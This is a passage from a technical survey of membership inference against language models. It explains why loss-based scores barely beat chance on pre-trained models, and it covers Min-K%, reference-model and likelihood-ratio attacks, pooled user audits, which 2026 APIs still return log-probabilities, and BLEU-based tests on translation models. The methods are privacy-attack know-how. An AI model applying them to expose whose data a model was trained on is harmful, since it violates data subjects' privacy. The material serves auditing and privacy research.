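Even if the tester has full probability access and can score the record's own text, the probability of the whole text is a bad membership score because it depends so heavily on length. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a 20-token text has a probability of $0.9^{20}=0.12$ and a 200-token text has a probability of $0.9^{200}=7\times10^{-10}$. The shorter text is more than a hundred million times as probable, even though the probability per token is the same. The average log-likelihood per token corrects for length, and is log 0.9, or −0.105, for both texts.

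Averaging does nothing about predictability, which differs enormously between texts. Consider another invented example, with two sentences of 20 tokens each:

| Sentence | In the training data? | Average log-likelihood | Average if the model had not trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate from a copyright notice | No | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| A sentence from a news report | Yes | −2.5 | −2.7 |

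The model did not train on the copyright notice, but it trained on thousands of similar notices and gives this one's tokens a geometric mean probability of 0.9. The news sentence was in the training data, but it contains names and figures that are hard to guess, so the mean for its tokens is only 0.08. Training raised the news sentence's average log-probability by 0.2, but the copyright notice's is still 2.4 higher. Any threshold that flags the news sentence as a member therefore also wrongly flags the copyright notice.

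The rise of 0.2 per token adds up to 4 over 20 tokens, so training on the news sentence made it about 55 times as probable ($e^4\approx55$). A tester who could compare −2.5 with −2.7 would notice this at once. But −2.7 is the value for a model that wasn't trained on the sentence, and no such model exists. Without an estimate of that value, the tester can only compare the news sentence with other sentences.

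A simple calculation shows how the rise from training and the spread between texts combine. Suppose non-members' scores follow a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and members' scores follow the same curve shifted up by $\delta$. The AUC is then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$. Take 0.5 as an illustrative value for $\sigma$. A shift of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.61. With the average rise of 0.0221 that Banaei and colleagues measured in OLMo 2, the AUC is 0.51, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

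A tester can improve on this by reducing $\sigma$. If a good baseline for each text cut the spread from 0.5 to 0.02, a shift of 0.0221 would give an AUC of 0.78. Much of the work on text generators is a search for such baselines. The developer's training choices largely determine $\delta$, and the tester cannot change it.

### One pass over a large corpus leaves a small gap

Duan and colleagues tested membership inference on language models trained on the Pile and found that it performed close to chance. Their results, published in 2024, became the standard evidence that membership inference fails on pre-trained language models. They drew members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its held-out test set, took both from the same sources, removed further duplicates and cut each text to at most 200 words.

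They compared the plain loss with four scores that adjust for predictability in some way. These are the AUCs for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters and trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates:

| Membership score | Whole Pile | Wikipedia | Mathematics problems | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.485 | 0.678 |
| Loss minus the loss of a reference model | 0.558 | 0.579 | 0.512 | 0.559 |
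| Loss divided by the text's compressed size | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.481 | 0.690 |
| Loss compared with that of slightly altered copies | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.475 | 0.660 |
| Average over the least probable tokens only | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.495 | 0.683 |

If predictability were the only obstacle, the adjusted scores should clearly beat the loss. On the whole Pile, three of the four have AUCs within 0.01 of the loss's. The fourth, which uses a reference model, does better, but its AUC of 0.558 is still close to chance.

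The adjustments could be poor. Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and found that most worked badly. A good reference model should be trained on the same kind of text as the target model but on different documents, and such models are scarce because developers tend to collect the same public web pages. We therefore can't tell from the table alone whether the scores were too crude or the target models had retained too little of their training data.

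Two further experiments point to the training itself. In the first, Duan and colleagues ran the attacks on copies of the Pythia models saved at different points during training. The attacks' success began near chance, rose quickly over the next few thousand steps and then declined as the models trained on more text. For each saved copy, the members came from the latest 100 training steps, so forgetting older text can't explain the decline. Duan and colleagues attribute the pattern to models overfitting early, when they have seen little data for their size, and generalising better later. The exception was the model with 2.8 billion parameters, on which the attacks stayed near chance throughout.

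In the second experiment, Duan and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained for different numbers of epochs on parts of C4, a large collection of web text. The AUC rose roughly linearly with the number of epochs. This helps explain why earlier studies had reported success with language models, because according to Duan and colleagues, those studies examined models that had trained on their data for more than ten epochs.

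With the reference-model score, the AUC on the whole Pile also rose with model size, from 0.511 for a model with 160 million parameters to 0.558 for the one with 12 billion. Removing duplicates from the training data lowered the AUC.

Duan and colleagues also blame overlap between members and non-members. When much of a held-out text appears in other documents, training on those documents raises its score too, which narrows the gap between members and non-members. On average, the training data contained 39.3% of the seven-word sequences in held-out arXiv papers and 41.0% of those in held-out PubMed Central articles. Non-members with less overlap were easier to tell from members, but selecting for low overlap also selects a different kind of text. Overlap can't be the main factor everywhere, because GitHub had the highest overlap, 76.9%, and most of the attacks worked best there.

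Later work has partly changed this conclusion. The near-chance figures apply to five scores that take fairly little compute, and Hayes and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.7 with an attack that takes much more. Banaei and colleagues did better still on OLMo 2, because their comparison run measured a separate baseline for each document, like the −2.7 in the invented example.

The apparent absence of evidence in 2024 was therefore partly due to weak scores. The rest is real, since even an ideal baseline failed to detect most single documents. Documents seen early in pre-training may be even harder to detect, because Banaei and colleagues inserted theirs late in training, and Duan and colleagues found that texts from the most recent training steps are noticeably easier to detect.

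### Why a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens doesn't mean more leakage

Hisamoto and colleagues note that generating text amounts to a chain of classifications, one for each token. On that view, a language model is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and a 200-token text gives a tester 200 predictions to examine. Shokri and colleagues found that classifiers with more classes leaked more, so one could reasonably object that a language model should leak more than any of those classifiers.

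With more classes, a classifier's output can differ between members and non-members in more ways, but something else has to cause those differences. In the purchase experiment, the cause was overfitting. Jebreel and colleagues used far more of the same data to train a classifier that also had 100 classes. It overfitted much less, and even the strong likelihood-ratio attack found few of its members.

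Pre-trained language models are at the far end of this range. OLMo 2 1B trained on thousands of tokens per weight, mostly in a single pass, so it had little opportunity to fit any one document closely. Fitting one too closely would also make its predictions worse for others.

Text also differs from class labels in that it often has several good continuations. Each customer in the purchase data has exactly one purchase style, and repeated training on a customer can push the classifier's probability for that style close to 1. After the words "The minister said on", any day of the week may follow. A model that trained once on a report ending in "Tuesday" may give "Tuesday" slightly more probability than before, but it can't make "Tuesday" nearly certain without doing badly on reports about other days. Membership therefore typically causes a small shift in a probability that stays well below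 1, which is hard for a tester to recognise without knowing the earlier value.

The objection is partly right because the separate token probabilities hold much more information than a single score for the whole sequence. They become very revealing once a model overfits, as Ilić and colleagues found with fine-tuned GPT-2. Anyone testing a fine-tuned model therefore has good reason to want every token probability.

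### Which token probabilities services return in late 2026

Researchers disagreed early on about whether a tester could expect to get the model's probabilities for each word it generates. Song and Shmatikov assumed in 2019 that the tester would have them. Hisamoto and colleagues thought it more realistic to give the tester only the translated text. In 2023, Tang and colleagues wrote that most public services offered at most a single confidence score for the whole sequence.

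OpenAI's newest models fit that pessimistic view. Most are reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they generate. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its 3 September entry that GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow "none", so they should still return log-probabilities when a developer switches reasoning off.

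OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. According to its guide to reasoning models, both reject requests with reasoning effort set to "none". If the rule for GPT-6 also applies to them, neither returns log-probabilities.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers, in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (2025). The interface showed the probability of each token the model chose and of the leading alternatives. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that requests that had previously worked began to fail for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, with the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model".

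In a separate thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision. The reply described the behavior as "WAI" (working as intended) and added that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply carries less weight than formal documentation, and this one covers only the 3.X models. A user in the other thread reports that log-probabilities also stopped working on the older Gemini 2.5, although J_Kvt still received them from 2.5 Flash.

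Anthropic offers an interface that lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's service. The documentation for this interface, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists both options for requesting log-probabilities as "Ignored" and the response field for them as "Always empty". A tester who requests them gets a normal answer and no error message, and could easily mistake the empty field for a fault in their own code. The document covers this compatibility interface, not Anthropic's separate native one.

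| Models | Token probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None | Stated in OpenAI's changelog |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Follows from OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Probably none | Inferred from OpenAI's two guides |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Output tokens only, with up to 20 candidates per position and reasoning switched off | Implied by OpenAI's GPT-6 guide and interface reference |
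| Gemini 3.X | None | Reply on Google's developer forum |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None | Stated in Anthropic's documentation |

Reasoning models would pose a problem even if the services returned log-probabilities for their answers. Each probability would depend on the reasoning text that came before the answer, which OpenAI does not show to customers. The tester would learn how probable a sentence was after that unseen reasoning rather than how probable it was on its own.

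How much a tester loses when a service withholds probabilities depends on how the developer trained the model. Duan and colleagues had every token probability for every text and still did little better than chance, so these probabilities would seldom have shown whether a typical document was in a pre-training corpus. If a company fine-tuned a model for several epochs on customer records, the probabilities could identify many of those records as members. A tester who sees only that model's text therefore has a signal to recover by other means.

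### Matching each cause to a remedy

The remedies below require different levels of access. A tester can work around four of the causes by measuring something else or finding a better baseline. No choice of signal removes the fifth, which is that a single pass over a large corpus leaves only a small gap between members and non-members. If training on a document barely changed the model, it also barely changed any measurement of the model's behaviour. The tester can still combine the faint signals from many documents, as Banaei and colleagues did, but the result then applies to the group and not to any single document.

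| Cause | Remedy | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too many possible outputs to list | Score one known text, token by token, with the chain rule | Probability access |
| The score describes the model's own wording | Score the record's text instead of the output, or measure output similarity between the two | Probability access for the first, text-only access for the second |
| Length and predictability outweigh membership | Average over tokens, then compare with a baseline such as a reference model or altered copies of the text | Probability access |
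| One pass over a large corpus leaves a small gap | None through the choice of signal; pool many records from the same source | Either |
| Services withhold token probabilities | Use output similarity or perturbation response, or estimate the probabilities from repeated samples | Text-only access |

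## Building a membership score when token probabilities are available

A tester who can score a chosen text token by token is usually running a model with public weights, or auditing a model for its developer. The obvious score is the average log-likelihood, $LL(x)$, but it depends far more on how predictable the text is than on membership. Researchers have proposed several corrections for this. In each formula below, a higher value suggests membership.

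### Correcting for repetition and difficulty

Some texts are easy to predict because they repeat themselves. If a licence agreement contains the same clause five times, a model can copy the later occurrences from the first, and the text gets a high average log-likelihood even if the model never trained on it. File compression exploits the same kind of repetition. The zlib score therefore divides by $Z(x)$, the size in bytes of the text after the compression program zlib has shrunk it:

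$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x)=\frac{LL(x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose two texts of equal length both have an average log-likelihood of −2, but one compresses to 100 bytes and the other to 200. Dividing the average log-likelihood by the compressed size gives scores of −0.02 and −0.01, so the less repetitive text ranks higher. This corrects only for repetition within the text, not for other easy guesses, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The formula also favours longer texts because it divides an average by a total, so a tester should compare texts of similar length.

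A second language model gives a better estimate of difficulty, because it also finds "Paris" easy. The reference score subtracts that model's average log-likelihood from the target's:

$$S_{\text{ref}}(x)=LL_{\text{target}}(x)-LL_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

This method resembles the likelihood-ratio attack but takes less compute, because it uses one existing reference model instead of many trained for the purpose. Its weakness is that the reference model may have trained on the same text. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) includes a version in which the reference is a smaller model pre-trained on the same data as the target. The subtraction then removes part of the evidence of membership along with the text's difficulty, and the score works only if the smaller model retained less of the text.

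### Looking only at the least likely tokens

Most tokens in a text are easy for any model, and averaging over them dilutes whatever the hard tokens reveal. The same paper proposed Min-K%, which averages over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. If $M_K(x)$ is the set of those tokens, the score is

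$$S_{\text{Min-K\%}}(x)=\frac{1}{|M_K(x)|}\sum_{i\in M_K(x)}\log f_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}).$$

Here is an invented sentence, "Mayor Quill resigned on Tuesday", with one token per word:

| Token | Target: probability | Target: logarithm | Reference: probability | Reference: logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 0.01 | −4.605 | 0.01 | −4.605 |
| Quill | 0.02 | −3.912 | 0.002 | −6.215 |
| resigned | 0.10 | −2.303 | 0.05 | −2.996 |
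| on | 0.30 | −1.204 | 0.30 | −1.204 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | −1.609 | 0.20 | −1.609 |
| Average | | −2.727 | | −3.326 |

The reference score is −2.727 + 3.326 = 0.599. About three-quarters of it comes from the name "Quill", to which the target assigns ten times the probability that the reference model does, and the rest comes from "resigned". For Min-K% with K = 40, the tester averages the log probabilities of the target's two least likely tokens, "Mayor" and "Quill", to get −4.259.

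Suppose the reference model behaves exactly as the target would have without this sentence in its training data. Without the sentence, Min-40% would have been −5.410, so training on it raised the score by 1.151, about twice the rise in the plain average. But a score based on two tokens also varies more from text to text than one based on five, so Min-K% improves on the average only if it increases the rise by a larger factor than the spread.

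The decision rule is easy to reverse by mistake. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% to check whether its test questions were in several models' training data. The paper gives the correct formula but states that texts scoring above the threshold were absent from the training data, when the method implies they were present.

A more basic problem is that a low probability means different things in different places. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words, because such texts contain few surprises. Min-K%++, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues, compares the true token with everything else the model might have predicted at that position. At each position $i$, the tester computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary,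 weighting each token by its own probability. The token's score is

$$s_i=\frac{\log f_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

and the text's score is the average of the lowest K% of these values.

Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.05 at two positions. Min-K% treats the two positions as equally surprising, but their normalised scores differ. At the first position, the model gives 0.90 to one other token and 0.05 to a third. The normalised score is −3 because the model strongly favours another token. At the second position, ten tokens, including the true one, have a probability of 0.05 each and fifty have 0.01 each. The score is +1 because the true token is among the most probable.

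The tester needs tens of thousands of probabilities at every position instead of one, so an interface that returns only the most likely tokens is not enough.

### Adding a prefix of non-members

ReCaLL, from Xie, Wang and colleagues, compares a text's score with and without other material in front of it. The tester chooses a prefix $P$ of texts that the model has not trained on, and computes

$$S_{\text{ReCaLL}}(x)=\frac{LL(x\mid P)}{LL(x)}.$$

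Both log-likelihoods are negative, so the ratio rises when the prefix makes the text less probable. If the model was trained on the text, an unrelated prefix mainly lowers the text's probability. With an unfamiliar text, the prefix can also raise the probability by providing context about style and subject. Suppose the prefix lowers a member's average log-likelihood from −2.0 to −2.2 and leaves a non-member's at −2.4. The ratio is then 1.10 for the member and 1.00 for the non-member.

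The method therefore uses each text as its own baseline, like methods that compare a text with slightly altered copies. But its scores depend on the prefix, which testers often take from recent documents because the model can't have trained on them. If the non-members in the test are also recent, the prefix especially helps the model predict them, so the ratio partly measures a text's age.

More elaborate formulas have not brought consistent gains. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compared several scores on five open models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. For the shortest texts, the average AUC was 0.622 for perplexity alone, 0.623 for Min-K%, 0.594 for Min-K%++ and 0.527 for the reference score. For the longest texts, Min-K%++ scored higher than Min-K% (0.602 versus 0.582). Without other knowledge of the target, a tester has little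 reason to expect any of these corrections to beat the plain average by much.

### Word ranks and a user's pooled texts

If people worry that a company trained a model on their messages, they seldom care about one particular message. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, tested whether a model had been trained on any of a given user's texts. They assumed that the tester sees the model's candidate words ranked by probability, but not the probabilities themselves.

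The attack used the rank of the true word rather than its probability because deployed services rarely released numerical probabilities, and those values are noisy over a large vocabulary. Ranks also carried a strong signal, since the models ranked a rare word much higher in a context from the training data than in a new context. For common words, the difference was small.

This also explains why their models hardly seemed to overfit. In the Reddit data, the most frequent 20% of words made up 86.9% of the training text, and those words dominate the average loss. The Reddit model predicted 18.4% of words correctly in its training data and 20.6% in new text, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen no sign of membership.

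Their procedure adapts shadow training to whole users:

1. The tester trains 10 shadow models on texts by other people, so that the membership of each of those people is known.
2. The tester queries a shadow model with a user's texts and records the rank of each true word. If a translation model should produce "Je t'aime", and ranks "Je" second and "t'aime" 213th, the tester records 2 and 213.
3. The tester counts how many of the user's ranks fall into each of a fixed set of ranges. The resulting histogram describes the user, however many texts they wrote.
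4. The tester trains a simple classifier to separate the histograms of members from those of non-members.
5. The tester builds the same histogram from the target's output and passes it to the classifier.

Song and Shmatikov tried this on small recurrent networks, an older design than today's language models, each trained on 300 users. One predicted the next word in Reddit comments, one translated TED talks from English to French, and one generated replies in film dialogue. With complete rankings and unlimited queries, the AUC was 1 on all three. It fell when the model ranked only its leading candidates:

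| Words ranked | Reddit comments | Translation | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.549 | 0.785 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.602 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| 50 | 0.648 | 0.973 | 0.660 |
| 100 | 0.788 | 0.981 | 0.714 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.975 |

The rare words that reveal membership usually rank far down the list, so a short list omits most of the evidence. For ordinary text prediction, current interfaces that return at most 20 candidates would be near the weak end of this table. Translation leaks more through short lists, probably because the source sentence limits the possible words so much that even a rare one can rank near the top.

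The choice of texts matters as much as their number. When the tester queried the sentences with the rarest words first, one query gave an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9, and eight gave an almost perfect AUC. With randomly chosen sentences, the audit performed poorly with fewer than eight queries. The audit also worked when the shadow models were trained on quite different material. For the film-dialogue model, it still reached an AUC of 0.969 using shadow models trained on technical-support chats and 500 ranked words.

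The audit performs worse as the number of people in the training data grows. With up to 1,000 Reddit users, all of its measures stayed at or above 0.95. With 4,000 users, the AUC was still around 0.9 but precision had dropped below 0.8, and with 10,000 users performance fell further. Song and Shmatikov did not expect the method to work on models trained on hundreds of thousands of people. The audit also failed when they trained a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can influence the model. That model ranked words almost identically in training text and new text, but it was less accurate.

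*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) has since applied pooling to larger models, combining the scores of paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets. As with Banaei and colleagues' groups of 20 documents, the result applies only to the group.

### Keeping the tokens separate

Averaging the token losses gives every token the same weight and discards their order. Rossi and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to compare the whole list of token losses, rather than one number per text, with the lists from shadow models.

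The simplest way to do this treats the tokens as independent and assumes that each token's score varies equally among models that trained on the text and models that did not. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a weighted sum,

$$\log\Lambda=\sum_i \frac{\mu_{\text{in},i}-\mu_{\text{out},i}}{\sigma_i^2}\left(s_i-\frac{\mu_{\text{in},i}+\mu_{\text{out},i}}{2}\right),$$

where $s_i$ is the target's score for token $i$, $\mu_{\text{in},i}$ and $\mu_{\text{out},i}$ are the average scores from shadow models trained with and without the text, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance among them. A token counts heavily if training shifts its score by a lot compared with how much it varies anyway. Suppose training shifts two tokens by 0.1 each, but one has a standard deviation of 0.05 across models and the other a standard deviation of 1. The steady token gets 400 times the weight. In a plain average,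 the noise from the other token would drown it out.

The probabilities of neighbouring tokens also tend to rise and fall together. If a model has learned a name, it may predict both the first name and the surname well, and treating them as independent evidence exaggerates the case for membership. Correcting for this requires the covariance of every pair of tokens. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 variances and covariances, far too many to estimate reliably from 63 shadow models. Rossi and colleagues therefore blended the measured values with a simple pattern in which the tokens are uncorrelated.

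They trained 64 models on a collection of conversations, using each in turn as the target and the other 63 as shadow models. The test texts were 10,000 ordinary sequences, each in half of the training sets. One group of models consisted of small recurrent networks trained from scratch for 10 epochs. The other consisted of copies of Pythia 1B fine-tuned for seven epochs. The figures are true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one false alarm per 10,000 non-members:

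| What the attack compares | Fine-tuned Pythia 1B | Small recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, separate variances for members and non-members | 2.72% | 0.01% |
| Average loss, one shared variance | 4.09% | 0.01% |
| Separate token losses, shared variances, no correlations | 20.72% | 0.04% |
| Separate token losses, shared variances and correlations | 18.81% | 0.87% |

On Pythia, the gain came from keeping the tokens separate, and modelling correlations, which Rossi and colleagues emphasise, made the result slightly worse. Correlations produced the gain only on the recurrent network, where the attack still missed more than 99% of members. The richer versions also need enough shadow models. With fewer than 16, the average loss with a shared variance did slightly better than they did.

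*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang et al., 2025) uses the order of the tokens without training shadow models. It tracks how the loss changes over the course of a text. Late in a repetitive passage, the loss may be low because the model can copy earlier words, so a low loss is better evidence of memorization where the preceding words leave many possibilities open. Averaging the loss over the whole text hides this difference.

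*Gap-K%* (2026) also uses position, but in a more limited way. It scores each token by the gap between the true token and the model's top prediction, then combines neighbouring tokens in short windows. It uses windows of six tokens for Meta's LLaMA models and three for the others because those sizes gave stable, near-optimal results. A tester with a different model and no known members cannot choose a window size this way.

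### Weak signals or weak leakage

When scores that take little compute do little better than chance on pre-trained models, either the scores fail to detect the evidence of membership or the models retain too little of it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations by running the likelihood-ratio attack at a much larger scale than earlier researchers. The published version of their study is *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

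The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on C4, a collection of web text. For each model size, a pool of texts twice the size of the training set was drawn, and each model was trained on a different random half. Members and non-members therefore came from the same source, and each text was in the training data of about half of the reference models.

To decide how many reference models to use, they first attacked a model with 140 million parameters. For each text, half of the reference models had been trained on it and half had not. Increasing the number in each half from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%. Going from 8 to 64 added 7.6%, and going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. They settled on 128 reference models in total, 64 trained with the text and 64 without it.

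They then trained each size for one epoch on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard recipe for getting the best model from a given amount of computation:

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
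| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

The largest model trained on about 20.4 billion tokens. The AUC shows no steady trend with size, and Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation for the drop at 489 million parameters. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more. In the table, the larger models also trained on more data, which reduces leakage.

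The attack was far more successful under less typical training, which shows that it can detect membership when a model retains enough of its training data. When the 140-million-parameter model trained on its 7 million texts for 10 epochs, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first epoch to 0.797 after the last. The starting value is lower than the one in the table, probably because of different learning rates and variation between runs. With only about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one epoch to 0.864 after two, and was close to 1 after 13.

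An AUC of nearly 0.7 still leaves most individual answers uncertain. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Since half of the candidates were members, picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the answer for a given text would stay the same if the model were retrained. They trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed that sets the order of the data. The AUC varied little across the copies (0.752, with a standard deviation of 0.007), but the answers for individual texts changed. They measured these changes with the flip rate, the probability that two of the copies lead to different answers about the same text. If a share $p$ of the copies leads to the answer "member", the flip rate is approximately $2p(1-p)$,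 which peaks at 0.5 when the copies split evenly.

At a 2% false-positive rate, 18.4% of members had answers that were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. A larger share, 39.8%, had a flip rate of at least 0.4, which means that the tester labeled the text a member for between about 28% and 72% of copies. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correctly identified members had coin-flip answers. For those texts, the tester was right about the model at hand but might well have been wrong about an equally plausible copy. Part of the reason may be that texts seen late in training are easier to detect, and the seed determines which texts come late.

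An attack can also detect that a text was in the training data even when the model is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring texts, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would continue with the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.0067, and most were below $10^{-43}$.

The study supports both explanations. The likelihood-ratio attack probably detects evidence that low-compute scores miss, since Duan and colleagues' best low-compute score reached only 0.558 on the Pile, although the models and corpora differ. But leakage also seems weak, because adding reference models soon stopped helping and the attack never reached 0.7 under ordinary training.

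Hayes and colleagues overstate their results when they describe them as an upper bound on what attacks using less compute could achieve. Their attack used only one loss value per text, and Rossi and colleagues showed how much information a single value can discard. Nobody has yet reported the token-by-token version at this scale. Banaei and colleagues also did better, with an AUC of 0.767, by using a closely matched comparison run. The best achievable AUC is therefore somewhat higher than 0.7 in favourable conditions, but a tester with one public model and without the resources for 128 others should expect an AUC well below that.

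### Automated search and signals from inside the model

People designed all of these scores by hand. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) uses language-model agents to design them instead. The agents propose a score in plain language, write the code, test it on known members and non-members, and store the result to guide later attempts. After 100 designs, the researchers pick the best and evaluate it on separate data. With text-only access to Pythia 1.4B, the chosen score reached an AUC of 0.730 on arXiv papers, compared with 0.547 for a hand-designed score. The researchers also tested the method with access to the raw scores behind the token probabilities, but only on models that process both images and text. On one set of images, the AUC rose from 0.594 to 0.752. However, a classifier that used only the images and never queried the model reached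 0.796, so the improvement may have little to do with membership. An automated search can exploit any difference between members and non-members, so a fair test set is even more important here than for a hand-designed score.

A tester who has the model's weights can use more than its probabilities. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) change the weights by one small step that makes the candidate text less probable. They record the loss, the true token's raw score and the model's internal activations before and after the step, and train a classifier on the changes. They report much better results than with probability-based scores, but their experiment doesn't show that the method would work on pre-training data, because they first fine-tuned the models to memorise the facts used as members. Some of their non-members were questions with deliberately wrong answers, so the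 classifier could have succeeded partly by separating true statements from false ones. Their explanation of why the method works is also inconsistent, since the abstract describes smaller internal changes for members and the introduction describes stronger ones.

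## Comparing the model's output with a known correct output

Translation and summarisation models train on inputs paired with reference outputs. Training raises the probability of the reference, so the model's output tends to move towards it. If a tester has both halves of a pair and the model's output is unusually close to the reference, the pair may have been in the training data. This comparison needs only the output text, whereas most of the scores in the previous section require token probabilities or ranks.

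This change in probability is visible in the output only when a word changes. In the earlier example of the sleeping dog, training made the reference translation more probable, but the model still returned a different one. If there had been only one other possible translation, and training had raised the reference's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the model would have switched to the reference. Output similarity therefore misses many small effects of training that token probabilities would show.

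### Word overlap and similarity of meaning

BLEU, a standard measure for translations, is based on the share of the output's word sequences that also appear in the reference. If $p_n$ is this share for sequences of $n$ words, then

$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $r$ is the number of words in the reference and $c$ the number in the output. The first factor penalises outputs that are shorter than the reference. Single sentences often share no four-word sequence with the reference, which would make the whole score zero, so a smoothed version adds one to the number of matches and to the number of sequences for every $n$ above 1.

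ROUGE is the usual measure for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each can be computed as a share of the output, a share of the reference, or an average of the two called F1.

Take an invented reference summary, "the council approved the new bridge", and two possible outputs:

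| Measure | "councillors voted for a new bridge" | "the council approved a new bridge" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| ROUGE-2 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 2/6 = 0.33 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Smoothed BLEU | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The second output shares three two-word sequences with the reference: "the council", "council approved" and "new bridge". All three texts have six words, so the ROUGE shares are the same whether the tester divides by the number of sequences in the output or in the reference.

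Both outputs are good summaries, and both would score highly on a measure of meaning such as embedding similarity. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, and the tester computes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A cosine near 1 means that the texts have similar meanings. BERTScore compares embeddings word by word, matching each word in one text with the most similar word in the other.

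### A translation model trained on ten million sentence pairs

Hisamoto and colleagues describe their translation experiment using three characters. Alice runs a translation service, Bob tests it, and Carol divides the data between them and marks Bob's answers. Alice trained a German-to-English model on 10,108,339 sentence pairs from five collections. From each collection, Carol chose 5,000 pairs that were in Alice's training data and 5,000 that were not. Bob could send each German sentence to Alice's model once, and he compared the output with the reference translation.

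Bob had about 5.6 million of Alice's training pairs, none of them among the test pairs, and used them to train ten shadow models. He then trained five types of classifier to recognise members from smoothed BLEU and the shares of matching one- to four-word sequences. The table gives the range of accuracies across the five types, compared with 50% for guessing.

| What Bob classified | Accuracy |
|---|---|
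| Single sentences, Alice's model | 49.9–50.4% |
| Single sentences, Alice's model, with its translation score added | 49.7–50.4% |
| Single sentences, Bob's own held-out shadow models | 50.0–51.1% |
| Groups of 500 sentences, Bob's own held-out shadow models | 62.5–70.0% |
| Groups of 500 sentences, Alice's model | 50–52% |
| Groups of 500 sentences, Alice's model, after adjusting for quality | 50–61% |

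For single sentences, Bob did no better than guessing. Differences between his shadow models and Alice's model can't be the main reason, because he also failed on his own models. The similarity features contained almost no information about membership, and the model's score for its own translation added none. A stronger classifier didn't help either, as the language model BERT was only 50.0% accurate when Hisamoto and colleagues fine-tuned it to read the translation and the reference directly.

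Testing sentences in groups worked better. Bob described each group by its overall BLEU and the distribution of its sentences' BLEU scores, and his classifiers correctly labeled up to 70% of groups from his own shadow models. On Alice's model, the same classifiers labeled almost every group a member. Her model was a better translator, with a BLEU of 42.6 on a standard test compared with 38.6 for the shadow models (on a scale of 0 to 100), so even its translations of unseen sentences were close to the references. Subtracting the average difference in BLEU raised the best classifier's accuracy to 61%. A real tester could make this correction by running some held-out sentences through the service.

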